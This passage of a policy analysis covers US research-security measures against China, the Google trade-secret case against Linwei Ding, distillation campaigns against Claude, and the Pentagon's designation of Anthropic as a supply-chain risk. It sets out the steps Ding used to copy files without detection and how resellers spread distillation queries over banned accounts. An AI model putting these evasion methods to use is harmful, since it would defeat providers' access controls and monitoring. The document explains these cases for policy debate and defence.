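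The government may have intended some of this loss of funding, since it wanted to pay for less joint work with China. But if the scientists stopped applying, as the survey suggests some did, the government lost their research without deciding that it was risky.

### Chinese citizens in the national laboratories

In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked the Energy Secretary to bar Chinese citizens from every national laboratory and from its information and technology, according to The Washington Times (2026). About 3,200 Chinese citizens had gained access to the laboratories in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents. The senators were particularly worried about the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's large AI programme. Shortly before the letter, Cotton had asked the White House to track open-source contributors.

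They argue mainly that Beijing can compel its citizens to hand over what they learn, and that vetting cannot reliably show who belongs to the Communist Party. China has also targeted these laboratories before, and the CIA concluded that China's spying in the 1990s gave it secrets about every deployed U.S. nuclear warhead.

*Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), the record of a hearing by the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, adds evidence of lax management. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories in the first Trump administration, testified that department policy had allowed their researchers to work for China at the same time, a practice he banned. Cotton complained that one in five foreign visitors was Chinese or Russian, while American scientists could not visit equivalent sites in those countries. The Americans' lack of access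 is a good reason to bargain for it, but it doesn't affect how much a visitor could steal.

Congress has already tried a narrower ban, which barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who lacked American residence from the three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. In February 2025 about 60 foreign scientists, mostly Chinese, lost access to the campus of one of these laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, and moved to a building off-site. One physicist could still run simulations there, but some colleagues no longer had the equipment they needed for their experiments. The law allows waivers, but Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, told Physics Today that in practice "that never happens".

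The narrower ban is easier to defend, because a single leak from a weapons laboratory could be catastrophic. A ban is much harder to justify at a laboratory such as Fermilab, which studies particle physics and publishes its results. The Energy Department already has a better tool, a "risk matrix" that sets stricter controls for more sensitive technologies. Under such a system, the department could let a Chinese astronomer keep working while closing an AI project to anyone without a clearance.

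A nationality ban would also miss Americans who take money. Geraldine Richmond, who oversaw the laboratories' research under President Biden, told the committee about a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work. She turned it down, but suggested that people with mortgages to pay might accept.

### What a flag is worth

The Defense Department has too many research awards for its staff to vet closely. Its inspector general found in May 2025 that two people were overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards. Checking each award once a year would leave them about nine minutes per award. About 80 percent of the Air Force awards that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could reveal problematic relationships. In January 2026 the Pentagon directed officials to find tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring", according to C4ISRNET.

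Software can scan 27,000 disclosures, but foreign agents are very rare among researchers. If 100,000 researchers include 10 foreign agents, a program that flags 90 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 9 agents and about 1,000 people who are not agents.

- Agents flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Others flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000
- Chance that a flagged person is an agent: 9 ÷ 1,009 = about 0.9 percent

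So 111 of every 112 flagged people are innocent, even though the program is right about 99 percent of the people it checks. Innocent people outnumber agents so heavily that even a small error rate flags far more of them than agents.

The flag is still useful as a lead, because it raises a researcher's chance of being an agent from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112. An analyst who spends half an hour comparing each flagged person's disclosures with other records would need about 500 hours in total, which is a reasonable amount of work to find nine agents. Suspending the funding of everyone flagged, however, would interrupt the work of 1,000 innocent people.

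A second check with the same accuracy would leave about eight agents and ten innocent people, and investigators could look closely at all eighteen. This only works if the second check uses different evidence, such as payments or access logs. An analyst who rereads the same publication records will tend to repeat the program's mistakes. (Nor does the absence of a flag clear anyone, since the program misses one agent in ten.)

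Real programs may have a false-alarm rate much higher than 1 percent. Jia and colleagues found that 31 percent of the internationally connected life scientists they studied had written a paper with someone in China. At that rate, a program that treated such papers as suspicious would flag 31,000 people in a group of 100,000. By Shannon's estimates, a program that flagged every undisclosed tie would flag nearly three-quarters of federally funded researchers.

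The Pentagon's rules do not allow it to refuse funding over co-authorship alone, but publication records can still mislead. In an AI-assisted report, Republicans on the House Select Committee on China named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. They also described a paper as Pentagon-funded when it only cited Pentagon-funded work.

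David Cattler, a former head of the agency that vets people for security clearances, told C4ISRNET that automation is necessary at this scale but should only support human analysts. The Pentagon says it uses the tools that way, though it won't disclose its criteria or how it weighs them. Some secrecy is sensible, because a spy who knew the criteria could evade them. But the Pentagon could show a flagged researcher the paper or job that caused the flag. The scientists affected by the committee's two errors could have spotted them in minutes.

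### Attempts to revive the programme

The House voted in September 2024 to re-create the China Initiative under another name, but the bill did not become law. *重启“中国行动计划”？* (张, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Gang Chen has said he is deeply disappointed that Congress is returning to the idea.

Some lawyers think the executive branch has already revived the China Initiative. Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, quoted Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, as saying in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Fisher said most of the investigations had not led to charges. According to 张, he also described a shift from prosecutions to civil suits, visa revocations and border checks. His account comes from a defence lawyer's practice, so it is better evidence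 of which methods are used than of how common they are.

If Fisher is right, these quieter methods avoid the publicity of an arrest but make mistakes harder to correct. Chen won because prosecutors had to prove their case to a court. A researcher who loses a visa while abroad usually cannot get a court to review the decision, and nobody has to prove that the suspicion was correct.

### Equal treatment

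Courts let the federal government treat foreigners differently from citizens, but a rule that singled out Chinese Americans would face the strictest constitutional test. In practice, suspicion of Chinese citizens easily extends to Chinese Americans. A program that looks for Chinese co-authors will flag many Chinese Americans even if it doesn't use ethnicity. In Jia and colleagues' sample, 28.5 percent of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were of Asian heritage, compared with 11.5 percent of the others. In 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian immigrant researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

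The best argument for giving extra attention to people with ties to China is that the Chinese government also singles them out. Anna Puglisi, a former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told the Senate committee that Beijing explicitly tries to exploit its diaspora, and that the United States must counter this while protecting the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity. Such recruitment makes some people more likely targets. But if 20,000 of the 100,000 researchers in the example were of Chinese descent and all ten agents were among them, the other 19,990 would still be innocent.

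John Yang, the president of the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, was one of three witnesses on 25 June 2026 at the House Select Committee on China's hearing *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). The alternative to suspecting everyone with Chinese ties is to deal with particular risks, as some measures already do. About 400 universities must now have research-security offices, which can help scientists correct a disclosure before it leads to an accusation. Tam Dao, a former FBI agent who runs research security at Rice University, told Physics Today that flags are common and that agencies want to find a way to approve the funding. A flagged researcher might take extra training, end one collaboration or turn down a foreign institution's money. These conditions can apply to a researcher of any nationality, and prosecutors can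 still charge anyone who steals.

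## Espionage against private AI companies

Linwei (Leon) Ding took more than a thousand confidential files about the computers his employer, Google, uses to train its AI models. His case differed from the China Initiative's university cases, which were mostly about what scientists had left off their forms. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government.

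AI companies also accuse Chinese rivals of opening thousands of fake accounts, asking American models millions of questions and training their own models on the answers, a method that requires no insider.

### What Ding took and how he copied it

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps its AI chips run efficiently, so he had permission to read most of what he later took. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes designs for Google's own AI chip (the TPU), the machines that hold thousands of chips, a custom network card and the software that divides work among the chips. The stolen secrets did not include the weights of Google's models.

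Between May 2022 and May 2023 Ding copied the files as follows:

1. He pasted text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his company laptop.
2. He converted the notes into PDFs.
3. He uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

Google logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors wrote that this method helped Ding avoid immediate detection. It probably worked because a PDF made from pasted text has a new name and no technical link to the original document. The destination may also have helped, since traffic from Google's offices to Google's own cloud is normal.

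The government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Feith's figure of more than 2,000 pages presumably covers only the documents that prosecutors charged as trade secrets.

### How Google found out

Google did not notice the copying for more than nineteen months, although its own records showed it. During that time Ding spent five months in China, where he helped a start-up called Rongshu raise money. Rongshu's chief executive had offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding then founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about his work for either company.

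On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the thousand earlier files. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

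Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as the company's chief executive. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the old uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days when he was in China. A login from China on one of those days should have triggered Google's alert for employees who seemed to be in two places at once, but prosecutors did not say whether it did. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before his flight.

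The decisive clue was a public business event, which anyone could have reported to Google. Searching the full upload history of any employee caught copying files once would have been an easy precaution. Google had reason to do this on 8 December but accepted a signed promise instead.

### What the case shows about the Chinese state

To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors only had to prove that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected a reading of the law that would require a foreign government to have ordered or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported.

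Prosecutors had some evidence, but all of it dated from months after Ding had finished the uploads for which they charged him. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited Chinese policies on AI. In December he prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and a Zhisuan memo discussed selling to government agencies and universities. Judge Chhabria concluded that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria saw no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government.

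The acquittal depends partly on how prosecutors argued the case. Ding downloaded the documents to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was already hoping for government customers. Prosecutors might have charged that download as a separate theft, but Chhabria found that they had not presented it to the jury that way.

The evidence suggests that Ding wanted to get rich, and it does not show that a Chinese agency recruited him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. China might still have gained from it. Ding told colleagues that they had experience of Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". If he had succeeded and sold the result to a military university, the damage to the United States would have been the same as if an agency had recruited him. His lawyer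 responded that for months Ding had "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal.

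Feith testified the next day and cited the January economic espionage verdict as a warning, without mentioning that the judge had set it aside thirteen days earlier. The theft convictions are enough to support Feith's point about insiders, but not the wider claim that Chinese intelligence services are already inside the laboratories.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, as well as on a start-up programme called MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the decision "egregious". The sanctions required a finding about stolen trade secrets but no proof of a link to the state, so the acquittal did not prevent them. They are a reasonable response to Zhisuan but harder to justify for MiraclePlus unless it knew what Ding had taken.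 The department's reported grounds for sanctioning MiraclePlus were that it had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company.

Chhabria had also said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. The espionage counts resembled the failed prosecutions of academics in that prosecutors added a claim about China that they could not prove. Unlike the academics, Ding had clearly committed a serious crime regardless of that claim.

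### How a distillation campaign works

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to the company, a developer there can get round this in roughly four steps:

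1. It buys access from a reseller that controls a large network of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 at once.
2. It sends questions on a skill that it wants its own model to learn, such as writing software or using tools.
3. The reseller spreads the questions over many accounts and mixes them with other customers' requests. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller opens another.
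4. The developer trains its model on the answers, or uses Claude to grade its own model's answers.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account. An account that sent them all within a month would average 22 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would therefore stop few of these exchanges unless it also stopped many honest customers. (Some accounts must have been much busier. Moonshot used hundreds, and if it used 500, its 3.4 million exchanges would average 6,800 per account.) Anthropic looks instead for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one question.

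The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's 150,000 were less than one percent of the total, but DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is unusually useful for training. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained several smaller reasoning models on only about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, about a fifth as many, could improve one skill but could not produce a leading model by themselves.

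Anthropic says it matched some of the traffic to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The claims are detailed, but they come from a competitor that holds the logs. OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Just Security, OpenAI also described DeepSeek employees writing code to collect answers automatically and hiding behind third-party routers, which pass requests on to several companies' models.

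The White House backed the companies on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in industrial-scale campaigns. Kratsios named no companies, as Defense One (2026) pointed out, and it is unclear how much of the government's information came from the laboratories. He described more modest results than some headlines did. He wrote that distilled models do not match the originals' full performance but can be sold for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

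### Theft, broken contracts or competition

Distillation is an ordinary technique that AI companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate". Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations within a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

Claude's answers themselves are hard to describe as stolen, because Anthropic sends them to paying customers, whereas Ding had promised to keep Google's files secret. American trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. But the same law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A company that lied about its identity and tricked a model into revealing reasoning that the provider normally hides would be closer to theft than one that only saved the answers.

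Breach of contract is much easier to show. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers, and its regional rules bar Chinese companies from using Claude. The false accounts may also amount to fraud. But an American judgment is hard to collect from a company in Beijing, and the reseller may disappear.

Critics can fairly point out that American developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books could be lawful but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. It would make sense to draw a similar line here between learning from a rival's product, which is normal competition, and opening 24,000 accounts under false names.

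Anthropic argues that distillation is a matter of national security because distilled models are unlikely to keep safeguards against helping with weapons or hacking. That danger is real, but any open-weight model poses it, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards. Anthropic's better argument is that distillation weakens export controls, because a company with few chips can save some of the computing it would otherwise use to find out what works.

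The size of that saving is uncertain. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House Select Committee, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have lagged American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Distillation would produce such a lag, because a company can't copy a model's answers until the model is released, but so would reading American papers and hiring good engineers. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its published counts of exchanges do not measure how much those exchanges improved any model.

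Congress's main response is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before the White House memo. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends further measures, including policies that address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the whole effort as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation".

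A list based on conduct is better than a ban based on nationality, and sanctions would give resellers a reason to turn away suspicious customers. But much of the evidence would come from the listed companies' American competitors, so the government should check the logs itself and let an accused company reply before publishing its name. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* describes the White House's promise to share intelligence with the laboratories. That promise is easier to support because it restricts nobody.

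### Feith's threshold and partnership

Feith is also worried about companies that, unlike Google and Anthropic, do not yet know that foreign rivals want their technology. A start-up may become important within months, for example because its prototype suddenly works, its material becomes essential for missiles or the armed forces come to rely on its satellites. Feith says that such a company has crossed a "counterintelligence threshold", and that the US government has no systematic way of noticing when this happens. Officials often learn of the company only when it wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in.

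Under Feith's proposal, the intelligence agencies would lead an effort to identify these companies, with the FBI and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Help and obligations would then come in stages:

| Stage | What the government offers | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| It crosses the threshold | Warnings, a named contact, security assessments, help with break-ins, advice on insiders and foreign investors | Nothing, since the help is voluntary |
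| It receives secrets, sensitive contracts or other government access | The same, plus that access | Meet stronger obligations |
| It is a leading AI laboratory | Classified intelligence, help with investigations and vetting, rapid coordination after an incident | Meet "serious standards" for access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response |

The last row comes from Feith's separate idea of a "security compact" with the laboratories. It is unclear whether a laboratory could decline the compact. Feith also wants any federal framework for frontier AI to include counterintelligence, and a standard in such a framework could easily become compulsory.

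The threshold is vague. Feith's examples are easy to recognise in hindsight, but an official would have to decide in advance whether a material is about to become essential. A mistake does little harm while the help is voluntary, but it would do more if investors began to treat an FBI visit as a sign that the company could no longer take foreign money or sell abroad. A list of America's most promising unprotected start-ups would also be very useful to Chinese intelligence. A simpler trigger would be evidence that someone is targeting a company, because officials could act on it without predicting which technologies will succeed.

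The partnership might have helped Google a little. An agency that followed Chinese start-up programmes could have told Google in November 2023 that one of its engineers was presenting himself as a chief executive in Beijing. But classified intelligence about spies would not have helped, since nobody has shown that a spy was involved.

### Clearances and company-run security

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner went further than Feith and called for extreme vetting of laboratory staff, including security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The case for this is that companies have not done enough themselves. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the government, interviewed insiders at leading laboratories and told The Washington Times (2024) that some assessments of their security were "totally untethered to reality".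 Gladstone did not say which laboratories had which problems, and its findings are now more than two years old.

A clearance requirement for everyone would probably need a new law. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or paid for. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons design, which a Cold War statute makes secret even if a private person thinks of it.

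Requiring security clearances would mainly burden foreign-born staff, since non-citizens cannot ordinarily hold them. The think tank MacroPolo found that among researchers at American institutions with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. According to an opinion column in Splice Today whose writer finds such figures alarming, seven of the first eleven people Meta hired for its superintelligence laboratory came from China.

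A first degree is only a rough sign of nationality. But suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 630 of whom took their first degrees abroad, and a third of those 630 are now American citizens. The other 420 could not get clearances, so the laboratory would lose two-fifths of its researchers or have to move them to other work. Some would take what they know to a foreign competitor, which the clearances were meant to prevent.

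| | Company-run security | Feith's partnership | Clearances for all researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born staff | Can stay, but may face informal suspicion | The same, with more official information behind the suspicion | Must leave or change jobs unless they are citizens |
| Hiring | Little delay | Some delay if the company asks for vetting | Often months |
| Whistleblowers | The company's logs may expose them | The company may also pass its logs to the FBI | They may commit a crime by revealing classified facts |
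| Privacy | The employer monitors work devices and buildings | The government may add its own records | The government asks about relatives, money, drugs and mental health |

Security clearances would have kept Ding out, but only by also keeping out every other Chinese citizen at Google. They also do not stop a spy who holds the required citizenship and passes the checks. Feith recalls that Soviet espionage ended America's nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave Moscow much of the bomb's design, had security approval to work on it.

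Whistleblowers are a problem for every version, because an employee collecting evidence of dangerous practices looks much like a thief on a monitoring system. Aschenbrenner, for example, warned OpenAI's board that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and OpenAI dismissed him for leaking in 2024. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with three outside researchers, while OpenAI said his warnings were not the reason for his dismissal. A Californian law that took effect in 2026 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it could not authorise them to disclose federal secrets.

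For most staff, better company security would be enough. Google already recorded badge scans, logins and file transfers, and could have caught Ding earlier by using those records better. A laboratory can require a second person to approve bulk copying, check declared outside jobs against company registers, and apply the same rules to engineers whether they come from Ohio or Shanghai. Feith's own list of warning signs for insider threats consists mostly of behaviour, such as hiding an affiliation or using access in unusual ways. An essay in The Cipher Brief that favours a much broader counterintelligence effort also insists that the effort must not discriminate against Americans of Chinese heritage.

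A few dozen people at each laboratory may be able to copy the weights of its best model. Government vetting is easier to justify for them and for the maintainers who can publish very widely used software. Even then, vetting should not simply exclude foreigners, and anyone who fails should be able to see the reasons and stay employed in a different role.

### China's controls on its own researchers

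China has gone much further in treating people as strategic assets. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and founders to avoid the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans before leaving and, after returning, describe whom they had met. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that Washington would detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

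Founders have faced similar treatment. Manus, a maker of AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of its founders from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the sale. Neither man seems to have been accused of spying. The Chinese government was concerned that valuable people and technology were moving to an American company.

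A travel ban can stop a researcher from taking a job in California this year, but nobody has published good evidence on how these controls affect China's AI industry over time. More Chinese-educated researchers now work in China, but that trend began before the reported restrictions. The likely drawback is that ambitious people leave earlier. A founder who saw what happened to Manus might register the company in Singapore and move there before anyone in Beijing considers it important. American start-ups would have a weaker incentive to do the same if crossing Feith's threshold ever brought restrictions instead of help.

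The United States could not easily copy China's approach. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the right to travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects, although in 1981 it let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. Security clearances would give the government some control by consent, because holders must report foreign travel, usually in advance, and can lose their clearance if they do not.

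## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

Most of the measures described so far respond to China or Russia. In March 2026 the Defense Department used similar laws against an American company, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) calls the designation unprecedented.

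Two federal courts then reached opposite results within a month. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. In Washington, two of three appeal judges found that the department had good grounds to exclude Claude. The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supplier that openly limits the use of its product poses the same kind of risk as one that secretly tampers with it.

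### The contract and the two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a good working relationship between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Before March 2026, the Pentagon's records did not mention any supply-chain risk from Anthropic.

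The military used a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, on looser terms than commercial customers get. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A promise to obey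 the law therefore could not satisfy Anthropic on surveillance. The department answered that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second implies that it is essential.

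### From a social media post to a formal finding

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The government then acted three times in five days:

1. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and some others. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".
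2. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".
3. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination.

Read literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The formal determination covered only work for the Pentagon.

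Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, the first working day after the posts. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms and took the dispute to the press. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

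### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the original version of the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in December 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers might tamper with military computer systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the 2018 act that also created the council of agencies behind government-wide exclusions, such as the later order against DeepSeek. Section 4713 lets an agency head act only for that agency.

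| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Defense Department | The head of any federal agency |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Products covered | Technology for national-security systems, such as weapons and intelligence networks | Most information technology that the agency buys |
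| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Hearing for the supplier | None required beforehand | Normally notice and 30 days to reply, but the agency may postpone this in an urgent case |
| Court | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

Both laws also apply to companies that do not sell directly to the government. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) explains that the department can use § 3252 to refuse consent for certain subcontracts or to direct its contractors to exclude a supplier. Neither law covers a contractor's unrelated business. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic.

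A supplier excluded under § 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). On 9 March, Anthropic filed there and also sued in San Francisco over § 3252 and the two posts, so two courts came to judge the same dispute.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims, without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She had four main grounds.

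To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. The government's lawyers argued that a contract negotiation is not speech. Lin answered that Amodei had joined a public debate about the military use of AI, and that the First Amendment strongly protects such speech. She relied on the officials' words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had counted the company's statements to the press against it in his memo.

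The government replied that Anthropic's refusal alone would have led to the designation. Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and granted clearances. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

This is the most contestable part of her ruling. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it rejected his terms, and he did so when it rejected them. That fits punishment for refusing a contract about as well as punishment for speaking. However, a refused contract does not explain the order to agencies that have nothing to do with war, or the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every company that supplies the military. Those measures look much more like an attempt to make an example of a critic.

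The government also asked Lin to apply the more lenient test that courts use when an agency disciplines its own employees or contractors. Lin held that the test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

The department gave Anthropic no hearing before designating it a supply-chain risk. The Fifth Amendment requires a fair process before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Damage to a reputation does not trigger that requirement on its own, but it does when the government also removes a legal right. Anthropic had lost its reputation as a safe supplier and its right to compete for federal work, so the department owed it notice and a chance to reply beforehand, unless the matter was urgent.

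Lin thought a hearing would have mattered, because Michael's main fear rested on a mistake that Anthropic could have explained in a letter. The government did not contradict Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department tests before deciding whether to use it.

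Section 3252 covers only the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, such as planting malicious code, but not positions a company takes openly in negotiations. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or "stubbornly" insisting on terms.

The department had also skipped steps. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. Department rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who ran research and engineering and was negotiating with Anthropic for the department.

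**Arbitrary reasoning.** Officials have to give genuine reasons for a decision. Hegseth announced this one on a Friday, and Michael supplied the reasons the following Monday. The reasons then changed in court. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic would probably alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in future versions, and by the summer the government said that real-time access was not its "true concern". Lin also noted that agencies were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws, and that the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it.

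Anthropic lost only its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin did not order anyone to buy Claude, and the department could still end its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The conflict was the U.S. war with Iran, which had begun the day after Hegseth's post.

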